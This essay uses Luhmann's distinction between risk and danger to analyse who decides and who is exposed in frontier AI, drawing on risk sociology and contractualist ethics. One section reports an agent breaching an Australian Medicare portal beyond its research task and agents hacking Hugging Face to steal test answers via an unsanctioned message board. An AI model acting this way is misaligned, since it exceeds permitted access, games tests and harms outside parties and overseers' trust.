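# Who decides and who bears it when AI risks fall on people outside the decision

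## Risk, danger and the difference a decision makes

Risk and danger mean much the same thing in ordinary English, but the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) gave them separate meanings. He called a possible loss a risk if it would follow from one's own decision, and a danger otherwise. *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), a glossary of his theory, uses the usual example of the umbrella to show how an invention can turn a danger into a risk. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet in the rain was a danger. Once every shop sells them, it becomes a risk, because somebody who arrives at work soaked could have brought one.

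The distinction matters most when one party decides and another bears the loss. A few companies now decide how fast to build the most capable AI models, how to test them and when to release them, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who had no part in those decisions. The same division existed decades earlier in nuclear power and the chemical industry, and Luhmann developed his terms in the years after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident.

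### Whose decision was it?

In *Risk* (2017; first published in English in 1993), Luhmann defines a risk as the possibility that a decision will cause harm that nobody expected or thought likely, provided that an observer can trace the decision to somebody. He defines a danger as a possible loss that comes from outside, including other people's decisions as well as storms and earthquakes.

Both definitions rest on attribution, meaning an observer's assignment of a possible loss to a cause. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito's test is whether a party, such as a person or a company, would still suffer the loss if it had decided otherwise. If it would not, the observer attributes the loss internally, to the party's own decision, and the party is running a risk. If it would, because the loss comes from the weather or a neighbour's decision, the observer attributes it externally and the party faces a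 danger. The observer may be the party itself or a court ten years later.

The same threat can be a risk for one person and a danger for another, depending on whether they decided to face it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sixteenth-century sailor who signs on for an Atlantic crossing and so takes the risk of capture by pirates. For a slave whose owner forces him aboard the same ship, the pirates are a danger, because he decided nothing. The paper adds that a sailor who has never heard of pirates cannot take the risk of meeting them. On Luhmann's account, however, others can attribute a loss to a decision afterwards, even if the person deciding had not thought of it. His version is more useful for new technologies, because their makers often fail to foresee what goes wrong, and it would be odd to count them among those who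 suffer dangers, rather than those who take risks, only because of their ignorance.

The word "risk" has long been tied to this question. Nobody knows its origin, but Luhmann found it in old sea-trade contracts, in clauses that settled who would bear a loss. In *Risikokompetenz*, Wolfgang Bonß (2022) describes the merchant's position in similar terms. The storm may come from God, but whoever goes to sea has to answer for that decision and for whatever follows, including pirate attacks.

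Observers may attribute the same loss differently. After a stock market crash, people in finance can look for the cause in their own trading, or they can blame politicians and excitable investors. Doing nothing can also count as a decision. Once doctors offer a prenatal test, expectant parents who ignore the offer have in effect declined it, and they risk not knowing what it would have shown. This is uncomfortable for people who live near a hazard, because each new means of protection gives observers another reason to say they chose their exposure, on the grounds that they could have bought a filter or moved.

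### Why safety drops out

Risk is usually contrasted with safety. Luhmann contrasted it with danger instead, because he held that no decision is safe. The Humanistische Union's *Der Zwang zur Entscheidung* quotes his line that the door to paradise stays sealed "by the word risk". Carrying an umbrella protects against rain but creates the risk of leaving it on the train. A driver who slows down to avoid an accident may arrive late, or another driver in a hurry may hit him. Turning down an opportunity risks losing its benefits. Paaßen and colleagues point out that German politicians who gave up nuclear power took the risk of depending on other sources of energy.

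If every option carries some possible loss, every decision is risky, so decisions cannot be sorted into risky and safe ones. Cases can still be sorted by whether a loss is a risk or a danger, which directs attention to who is deciding and who is not. According to Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, more research does not restore safety, since people who learn more about a situation also learn of more ways it could go wrong.

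Luhmann argues that no decision is completely safe, but some are still safer than others. A driver at thirty kilometres an hour is less likely to kill a pedestrian than one at ninety, and "no decision is safe" would be a poor excuse for driving faster.

### One party's risk, another's danger

When one party's decision can harm someone else, the same possible harm is a risk for the first and a danger for the second. For example, politicians who decide to run a nuclear power station near a border take a risk in exchange for cheap electricity. A family living across the border faces the same reactor with the same probability of failure, but for them an accident is a danger, because they did not make the decision and may have no vote in the country that did.

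Paaßen and colleagues apply Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to the use of AI. A company that relies on an AI system to make decisions takes a risk, while the people affected by those decisions face a danger. For example, a health insurer might score customers on their likelihood of future illness and raise premiums accordingly. The insurer chose the system and can drop it, but the customer usually can do neither. This difference is why Luhmann tied trust to risk and spoke only of confidence where there is danger.

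People react differently to the same harm depending on whether they chose to risk it. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito observe that smokers accept the damage they do to themselves but object to polluted air, even when they know that smoking is worse. This is not obviously a mistake, because the smoker gets something out of the cigarette and can stop, whereas he gets nothing from a factory's smoke and can't stop it. The three writers also claim that no rational argument can convince residents that the risks of a planned power plant are acceptable, however small the probability. That claim goes beyond the definitions of risk and danger, which imply only that the operator and the resident are answering different questions. The operator is asking whether the venture is worth it, and the resident is asking why she should bear its consequences. Finding out whether residents ever accept an answer would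 require studying them.

### Hazard, external cost and the risk society

Engineers draw a different line. For them a hazard is anything capable of doing harm, such as a tank of chlorine, and the risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Bonß gives the form that insurers favour:

risk = expected damage × probability of occurrence

On this measure, a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of losing €1 billion equals a one-in-ten yearly chance of losing €1 million, because both come to €100,000 a year. The result does not depend on who decided to create the hazard. A chlorine tank is a hazard to both its owner and the family across the road, but in Luhmann's sense the owner runs a risk, having decided to install it, while the family faces a danger.

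The formula works well for motor insurance, where companies have decades of claims to count. Bonß thinks it works less well where people can dispute both of its numbers, as they did over nuclear power, and he notes that it leaves out the gains people take risks for. Luhmann wrote more bluntly that if risk were only a problem of measurement, "it is not quite clear what all the fuss ...".

Luhmann also proposed a correction, which he called the disaster threshold. People accept the result of a calculation like this only if the possible loss stays below the point where they would experience it as a catastrophe, however improbable it is. Subsistence farmers avoid gambles with good average returns because one bad year could leave them without seed, and businesses short of cash behave similarly. Luhmann suspected that the threshold differs greatly between those who make a decision and those it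 affects, which seems right in many cases. A company with forty plants can carry on after losing one, but a household next to that plant could lose its only home. Even if the two agreed on the probability of an accident, they would still disagree about the size of the loss.

An external cost, in economics, is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker, who therefore leaves it out of the calculation. For example, a factory saves money by not filtering its smoke, and the soot dirties the neighbours' washing. External cost overlaps with danger, but either can occur without the other. If the soot arrives every Monday without fail, the neighbours bear an external cost but face little or no uncertain loss. The more important case is danger without an external cost. Suppose the government charges the factory a tax equal to the harm it is expected to do. This largely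 solves the economist's problem, because the factory now counts the full cost before deciding. But the factory still makes the decision, and the neighbours are as exposed as before to whatever harm remains. Even if the tax money goes to them, they are being paid for something nobody had to consult them about.

Luhmann's best-known rival on the subject was Ulrich Beck, another German sociologist, who coined the term "risk society". In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book *Risk Society*, Beck (1986) argued that advanced industrial countries produce risks as systematically as they produce wealth. Conflicts over who gets the goods then overlap with conflicts over who gets the hazards. Beck contrasted the personal risks Columbus took with the dangers of nuclear fission, which threaten everybody, eventually including the people who profit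 from it. He used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for an arrangement in which companies, regulators, courts and experts all contribute to a hazard under rules that let each of them avoid being held responsible for it.

Beck used "risk" and "danger" more or less interchangeably, and most of his cases were technological. Luhmann's terms apply just as well to a marriage or an investment. According to Kaufmann and Wichum's *Risk and Security* (2016), Beck began from the catastrophic potential of modern technology, and Luhmann from the pressure on modern people to decide about a future they cannot know. The theories are easier to combine than the quarrels between Beck and Luhmann suggest. In Luhmann's terms, organised irresponsibility is a condition in which no loss can be successfully attributed to a decision, so everyone, including the people who caused it, sees a man-made loss as a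 danger.

### Is one danger as real as another?

Luhmann wrote that the outside world "knows no risks", because it contains no expectations or probabilities until an observer brings them to it. This seems to put a village downstream of a leaking waste dump on the same footing as a man who is frightened of radio masts. Both attribute a possible loss to somebody else's decision, and nothing in the theory appears to make the village's exposure more real than the man's. *Riskante Technologien*, a German volume, recounts that Beck, in *Gegengifte* (1988), rejected what he called cultural relativism about dangers and insisted on their objective force. The same volume adds that his examples came from science, and so from the instruments modern societies use to observe dangers. Beck therefore also relied on observers to identify the dangers he called objective.

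Part of the objection goes away once the size and likelihood of a harm are kept separate from the decision to which an observer traces it. Luhmann's distinction concerns that decision. It therefore differs from the one Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) draws in *Philosophical Perspectives on Safety and Risk* between objective risk, where bad things can happen, and subjective risk, where somebody thinks they can. Cigarettes, for example, damaged lungs long before doctors understood how. According to *Risiko und Raum*, medical knowledge turned smoking into a risk that people could decide to avoid. Likewise, the toxicity of the village's drinking water does not depend on anyone's point of view.

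Attribution still depends on someone making it, but people can get it wrong, and others can show that they did. Anyone who attributes a loss to a decision is claiming that the decision-maker had another option and that taking it would have prevented the loss. Records and witnesses can provide evidence about both claims. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, who are not critics of Luhmann, likewise hold that a system's surroundings have forms of their own and do not passively fit whatever the system makes of them.

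Japan had such a dispute after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to the disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Political and business leaders at first described the accident as a natural disaster beyond every scenario they had assumed. Many citizens, journalists and sociologists called that an evasion. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* describes the quarrel as an attribution conflict, because the parties disagreed about whether the accident was a natural danger or a man-made risk, rather than about the size of the risk. A commission of the Japanese parliament then investigated, and its report examined the responsibility of both the operator, TEPCO, and the government. Someone had to make the attribution, but it could be tested against evidence about what the operator knew beforehand and what it could have done, which would not be true of a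 mere difference of outlook.

Evidence cannot fully settle which decision counts, though. TEPCO's choices about sea defences, the regulator's approval and the national decision to build reactors on that coast may all pass the test of "no loss without this decision", and choosing among them is partly a judgement about who ought to have acted. Iguchi also argues that the parliamentary report, by concentrating on the failings of the company and the state, treated nuclear technology itself as blameless and made the disaster look like an ordinary accident that better management would have prevented. Luhmann would probably have resisted the reply too, since he denied that calling something a risk or a danger is simply true or false. But the reply requires only that some attributions hold up better under inquiry than others, and the Fukushima leaders' first account did not hold up well.

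### Labs, training and deployment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them are called labs, although several are very large businesses. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To train a model, a lab feeds enormous quantities of text, images and computer code through a neural network running on many thousands of specialised chips. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts that material well. Further training then rewards the model for useful answers and completed tasks. Deployment means putting the model to use, and it can begin with the lab's own staff before the public has heard of the model. A lab can also sell access to customers while keeping the weights on computers it controls, which allows it to change or withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights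 instead, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the lab cannot withdraw it.

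## Who decides and who is exposed in frontier AI

A frontier model passes through at least six decisions on its way to the public. A lab decides whether to train it, test and use it internally, sell access to it, and publish its weights. Businesses and governments then decide whether to adopt it, and individuals decide whether to use it. The people who can refuse and the people exposed without a say change from step to step.

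The decision to train a model involves the fewest people. A lab's leaders choose how large the model will be and what it will learn to do. Investors can withhold money, engineers can resign, and the firms that supply chips and data centres can decline the order, though they would lose business from some of their best customers. A government can forbid the training if its laws allow. Everyone else usually hears of the model when the lab announces it. This matters more now that training can affect computers outside the lab. When training meant predicting text, a model in training could affect little beyond the lab's own computers. Labs now also train models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser, and some of the practice tasks involve other people's websites.

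### Two incidents before release

The lab also decides how to test a model internally, including what the model may connect to and which safeguards to leave off. At this stage, there are no customers who could refuse. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not intend to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. The model should have used published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached anyone's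 medical records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that the breach had happened "during internal training and evaluation", which are the first two steps.

OpenAI decided to run a model with reduced safeguards on tasks that sent it onto the live internet, although nobody at the company decided to enter the portal. By Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito's test, the breach was OpenAI's risk because it would not have happened if the company had decided otherwise. OpenAI has since brought in controls to block live internet access, which suggests that it had another option. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, also had decisions to answer for, since its staff later confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. An observer could count the breach as the agency's risk too. Australia's 27 million residents had no part in either organisation's decisions,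 so for them the breach was a danger, although a small one on this occasion. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics.

The residents were also the last to hear about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave some of the later dates in his *Press conference* (2026).

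| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
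| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and the government took another 14 to tell its citizens. Albanese objected to the company's delay and to its use of a public mailbox. He said his own government had needed time to establish the facts. That is a fair reason, but according to messages described by Information Age, staff in Canberra had also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon also offered support for laws requiring labs to report such breaches.

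Early on, the agency depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But in its public statement later that month, as Gibson reproduces it, the company listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing old test runs after a different incident. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with the safeguards off. According to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the model attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. This time, OpenAI had not meant to give the agents internet access. The campaign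 site *Do not accept*, citing Reuters, reports that there were about 1,200 agents and that around 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Hawkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* that OpenAI did not at first realise the model was its own. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the agents as its own on 21 July. The first outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. It describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

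When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not attribute its loss to anyone's decision. OpenAI's records contained the facts needed to do so, but OpenAI had not yet connected them with the attack. If Hugging Face's staff had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might never have begun the review that found the Medicare breach, and Australians might still not know about it.

### After release

A lab decides when to release a model and with what safeguards. Customers can refuse to buy access, but the people they deal with have no such choice. Someone who receives a fraudulent message written with a chatbot has no contract with the lab and probably doesn't know which lab made the chatbot.

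A lab cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights. Once they are published, everyone with a copy decides separately what to do with it. People who object to a hosted model can press the lab to change it, or press a regulator to order its withdrawal. If the weights are already published, the same order would stop the lab from distributing more copies but would not remove the existing ones. The split between risk and danger is therefore firmer for the people exposed, because they have lost a party they could have appealed to.

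When a lab publishes a model for anyone to download, it becomes less clear who is responsible for the risk of misuse. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the attack may depend on both the attacker's decision and the lab's. The lab can correctly say that the attacker decided, but it still had a part in the attack unless the attacker could have done the same with some other model. Publication also benefits people outside the lab. A university or a hospital can examine and run the model without the lab's permission, so some people who were only exposed to the technology can now make decisions about it.

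Businesses and governments then decide whether to use these systems. Technology Decisions' *OpenAI opens Australian office* lists some of OpenAI's Australian customers: the Commonwealth Bank uses its technology against scams and fraud, the supermarket chain Coles has given its corporate teams tools built on GPT-5, and La Trobe University plans to offer a version of ChatGPT to staff and students by 2027. Like the health insurer in Paaßen and colleagues' example, the bank can drop the system. A customer whose payment the system wrongly blocks can at most change banks, which helps only if the new bank does things differently.

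Services Australia also runs Centrelink, the country's welfare service, whose claimants can't switch to another provider. It has been trialling AI that looks for signs of claims made in someone else's name. According to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*, the agency had "no current plans" to let AI decide who is entitled to payments. Scarlet Wilcock, a university lecturer who studied an earlier model that Centrelink built in 2014 and later dropped, doubted that the agency could run such systems lawfully and ethically. Services Australia was therefore affected by OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI's agent breached it, and in the same year was making its own decisions about AI that affect the people who depend on it.

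An individual user who asks a chatbot about his own chest pain chooses to take a risk, at least if he could have called a doctor. How much of a choice this is depends on what he knows, and he knows far less than the lab about how often the model gets such questions wrong. A landlord who pastes her tenants' letters into the same chatbot also chooses to use it, without her tenants having agreed. The divide between those who decide and those who are exposed is weaker for users like her, who make some of the decisions, but it remains for the tenants, who are exposed to decisions by both the lab and the landlord. An employee or student whose institution requires the tool has hardly chosen to use it at all.

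### Who is most vulnerable, according to experts

The largest attempt to map these positions is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to weapons, the experts rated seven types of party from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were and how responsible they were for dealing with the problem. Experts rated only the areas they knew, so the number of raters per area varied from 34 to 163.

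The experts rated users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions without necessarily using AI themselves. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, were rated the least vulnerable, at 2 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose models typically got 3 or 4, mostly because they could face lawsuits, regulators or a damaged reputation. But for responsibility, the experts gave these developers 4 or 5 on nearly every risk and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 or 5 on most, while affected stakeholders got 2 or 3.

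These ratings are close to Luhmann's distinction but don't measure it. A skydiver is vulnerable but has made a decision, and so have many of the users. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who ought to act, who is able to and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so a regulator can score highly for failing to stop something that a lab decided to do. The affected stakeholders most clearly match people facing a danger in Luhmann's sense, since they are highly vulnerable and have little responsibility.

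Infrastructure providers are among the few outsiders who could refuse to take part at the training stage, yet the experts consider them only slightly vulnerable to most of the resulting risks. The exceptions include cyberattacks and environmental harm. These findings call for some caution because the category combines sellers of computing power with sellers of data.

The panel has other weaknesses. Some of its members had put themselves forward, which probably favours worried people, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Nobody asked a sample of the affected stakeholders how vulnerable they felt. The study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank, is an OpenAI customer; it reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or their interpretation. Still, the agreement was strongest where it matters for this question. The experts reached consensus on 81% of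 the ratings of "extremely vulnerable", against 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. (Consensus meant that at least 90% of answers lay within a point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.)

Saeri and colleagues point out that it is normal for the people vulnerable to a risk to differ from those responsible for preventing it. Passengers suffer when an aircraft fails, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing the failure. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules that give the responsible parties a reason to take care. Saeri and colleagues found that these were missing or undeveloped in AI.

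### Lab staff, and people who lose by caution

Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger depends on who decided, so the public still faces a danger rather than a risk even if a lab's leaders would share the loss. Those leaders sometimes defend their position by saying that they and their children would suffer in a catastrophe too. Airline passengers find it reassuring that the pilot would also die in a crash, and people who live under the flight path may too, but unlike the passengers, they didn't choose the flight.

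Sharing the risk does give decision-makers a reason to be careful, which weakens the split between those who decide and those who are exposed. But this applies only to losses large enough to reach the lab. The Medicare breach exposed files from an Australian agency, not those of anyone at OpenAI. Unlike outsiders, staff also stand to gain salaries, shares and reputation from success, and a person may accept a gamble with his own life that his neighbour would refuse.

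Inside the lab, too, some people are exposed to risks that others decide to take. An engineer who argued unsuccessfully against a release had more say than anyone outside the lab, but she did not make the decision. She can resign, which would end her involvement but leave her just as exposed to a catastrophe.

People who would benefit from a model can be harmed by a decision to withhold it. If a lab holds back a system that would have sped up the search for a treatment, patients may die because of the delay, and they had no more say in the decision than the people a release might have harmed. Pearlman reports that when an Australian MP asked Kwon for a one-minute case for AI, Kwon spoke of scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Citing the attack on Hugging Face, Willison argued that unequal access to capable models is hurting people's ability to secure their software.

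The split between decision-makers and affected people holds in this case, but it doesn't by itself support caution. Luhmann's point that no option is safe applies to delay as much as to release, and either choice is made by some people and affects others. Reasons to prefer one include the size and likelihood of the losses, which may differ greatly, and the fact that published weights can't be recalled, whereas a delayed release can still go ahead next year. These reasons have to rest on evidence about the model and, where the question is whether anyone may impose a harm on people who have not agreed to it, on moral argument.

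### Rivals and governments

Labs often justify their speed by pointing to other labs. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development or delaying deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. It dropped the commitment in 2026. *Do not accept*, citing *TIME*, reports that Anthropic said a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. On this argument, if someone else will build the dangerous system anyway, the catastrophe would happen whatever the lab decides. The lab can then regard the catastrophe as an outside danger and its own speed as a precaution.

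A lab can lower the total risk of catastrophe by stopping its own work, even if its rivals carry on. Suppose the lab's work has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' work has a chance *q*, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent and that the rivals carry on regardless. The chance of at least one catastrophe is *p* + *q* − *pq* if the lab continues and *q* if it stops. Continuing therefore adds *p*(1 − *q*), which is zero only if the lab's work is harmless or the rivals are certain to cause a catastrophe. If both chances are 5%, stopping cuts the total from 9.75% to 5%, a reduction almost as large as the lab's own 5% risk.

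The better version of the argument is that a careful lab at the front might make its rivals safer, by setting standards they copy or discovering protections they can use. To take invented numbers, if the lab's presence cut its rivals' chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 4% but added a 5% chance of its own, the total would fall from 10% to 8.8%, and the public would be slightly better off. But the lab's presence could also make its rivals hurry. If their chance rose to 12% instead, the total would be 16.4%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and the lab that has to make them earns money if it concludes that its presence reduces the risk.

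Even if the favourable estimate is right, it justifies the lab's decision to take a risk but doesn't make that decision someone else's, so the lab is still responsible for the 5%. When every lab uses this argument, each is right that it can't control its rivals' decisions, but each is also one of the rivals that the others can't control. If they all treat the race as a danger from outside, a catastrophe that several companies helped cause would seem to be no company's decision, which is very close to what Beck called organised irresponsibility. People outside the labs still face a danger from each of them, and the split between those who decide and those who are exposed remains.

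The argument does identify a real problem for a lab acting alone. As Saeri and colleagues note, a developer that slows down loses ground to its competitors, while the safety benefits go to everyone. That is a reason for a rule that binds all the labs, and it supports racing only if such a rule is unachievable. Experts in the Delphi study estimated that pragmatic efforts by companies and governments would reduce the chance of competitive dynamics causing catastrophic harm within five years to about 7%, from 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimates are rough because each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be. *Do not accept* adds that Cold War rivals agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Those rivals were governments, though, and companies would probably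 need governments to make any similar agreement binding.

Governments may also want AI developed quickly. The Delphi study's definition of competitive dynamics covers states in an AI race as well as companies. When a government presses labs to move faster, perhaps to stay ahead of another country, it takes over part of the decision, so it is too simple to divide the parties into labs that decide and a public that bears the risk. The lab can attribute its haste to national policy, and the government can attribute that policy to its foreign rival. Voters in that country fall between the two groups. They have a small share in choosing the government, but one vote cast on many issues gives them little say in decisions about training runs.

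Americans who disliked a policy of haste could vote against it, but people in other countries could not, and their own governments may have mixed motives. Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest in research and development there, as Pearlman notes, and it was considering tighter rules for the same companies after the breach. It makes a decision on Australians' behalf when it invites the labs in, but it had about as little say in OpenAI's internal tests as its citizens did. Australians who objected would have to rely on their prime minister to complain, as Albanese did to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, three months after the agent had entered the portal.

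## Whether anyone may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Australians had no say in the tests that led to the Medicare breach, but this alone doesn't show that OpenAI wronged them. Everyone exposes strangers to some chance of harm, usually without asking. Anyone who thinks the labs are acting wrongly needs a further argument, which has three premises:

1. Exposing people to serious possible harm without their consent wrongs them, unless those who do it can justify it to them.
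2. Labs expose people in this way when they develop frontier AI.
3. The justifications that the labs offer fall short.

Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing people to a risk, in the everyday sense of a possible harm, without their consent. Consent means agreement given beforehand by someone who could have refused. In Luhmann's terms, someone who imposes a risk makes a decision that creates a danger for another person.

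### Why the right not to be exposed can't be absolute

Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that each pedestrian there will die. If people had an absolute right not to face such risks, nobody could drive, fly a plane over a farm or heat a house with coal. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their survey of the philosophical literature, *The Moral Problem of Risk Imposition* (2011). The first premise therefore fails without its "unless" clause, and anyone who keeps the clause has to say what would count as a justification.

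One answer is that people's right not to be put at risk lapses when the probability of harm is low enough. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson recalls Robert Nozick's objection that rights have no such lower limit in other cases. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny, so a believer in rights can't easily explain why imposing a tiny chance of death wouldn't violate them too. A limit of one in a million might be sensible, but the reasons for it would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

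Asking everyone for actual consent works only when few people are affected, as when a village votes on a nuclear waste store. Hansson points out that if every resident of a city could veto every risk, people could block each other from driving or burning coal, leaving everyone in deadlock.

Hypothetical consent avoids the vetoes by relying on what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that reasonable people treat uncertainty differently. Someone who judges each option by its worst outcome would refuse a technology that might kill everyone, while someone who averages the outcomes might welcome it. A philosopher can secure agreement by assuming that everyone follows the same rule, but then the rule decides the outcome without any need for agreement.

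Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something overrides it. Total benefits that exceed total risks are not enough to override it, because a polluting factory in Sweden may benefit the country as a whole while its neighbours bear the entire health risk and get a small share of the gains. But requiring each exposed person to gain from each risk would be too strict. A stranger's car trip does nothing for the pedestrians he passes, though they may gain from an arrangement that lets them drive too. People can also exchange different risks, for example when I live near a factory that makes something you use and you live near one that makes something I use.

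Even a system that benefits everybody could be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore requires that exposure be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Anyone who wants to expose a person to a risk must then explain why that person should bear it, as well as why the risk is worth taking at all. Hansson thinks debates over nuclear power often went wrong because supporters talked about how small the risks were while opponents questioned whether it was acceptable to impose them.

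This is the most useful of the answers, but it leaves open what her advantage is measured against. Ms Smith may be better off with frontier AI than with no AI, but worse off than if the labs had released the same models two years later after more testing. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. On that view, the labs have to defend how they develop AI, including how fast, and showing that AI is better than no AI isn't enough.

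### What the farmer under the flight path could reject

Contractualism, as developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, makes the idea of justifying something to each person more exact. It holds that an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. In Endörfer's example, we may not kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

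Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will be harmed. Endörfer discusses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Over his lifetime, he has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm to a falling aircraft part, and ten million people are in the same position. Ex ante contractualists judge air travel by each person's prospects beforehand. They discount Jeb's complaint about a severe injury by its low probability, which makes it weaker than the complaint of a traveller who would lose the chance to fly. Ex post contractualists judge air travel by how it is likely to turn out. About ten people will be severely injured, and each of them can object to the full injury, even though nobody yet knows who they are.

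The ex post view seems to forbid flying, which is the usual reason for preferring the ex ante view. Endörfer replies that compensation changes the result. If $500,000 would fully make up for a lost arm, and the ten people injured each receive it, they no longer have the weightiest complaint. He argues that the ex ante view can't explain why they should get it. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person hit, and costs the same $5 million. A risk-neutral Jeb would have no reason beforehand to prefer one to the other. But after the accident, it would be callous to tell him that he had already received his 50 cents.

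Endörfer's objection to the ex ante view is convincing, but his own view is very demanding when the harm is death, which no payment can compensate for. It forbids any practice that will almost certainly kill someone, unless stopping the practice would cause more harms of the same kind. He allows ambulances to break traffic rules because they save more people than they run over. He also accepts that airlines perhaps shouldn't fly over homes if the debris could kill, which many people would take as a reason to reject his view.

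### Ten expected deaths in a city

The tests lead to different conclusions in a simple example. Suppose a city of one million people is considering an industrial process worth €500 a year to each resident. In one version, every resident has the same small, independent chance of dying from it. In another, the whole risk falls on the 1,000 people who live beside the plant. In a third, the only possible accident is an explosion that would kill everyone in the city. The table values each death at €5 million, as a government economist might.

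| | Risk shared by all | Risk borne by the neighbours | One accident kills all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each one's yearly chance of death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that anyone dies in a year | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 0.001% |
| Yearly benefit minus expected loss, for each exposed person | €450 | −€49,500 | €450 |

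Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rates all three the same, because the city as a whole gains €450 million a year in each. Hansson's rule and the ex ante test both distinguish the shared risk, from which everybody expects to gain, from the concentrated one, in which 1,000 people lose heavily so that the rest can gain €500 each. The other residents could pay €50 each to the neighbours, which would leave everyone with an expected gain of €450 and, on paper, make the concentrated risk as good as the shared one. But economists get figures like €5 million from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and few would accept a roughly 10% chance of dying within a decade at the same rate. The payment also gives the neighbours no chance to refuse.

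Unless the process also saves at least as many lives, the ex post test rejects both the shared and the concentrated risk, because somebody will almost certainly die. It may well allow the third version, because Endörfer holds that an ex post contractualist can discount a harm that probably won't happen to anyone, and the explosion probably won't happen. Ex post contractualism could therefore restrict the risk from falling aircraft parts while permitting a small chance of destroying a city, which seems backwards.

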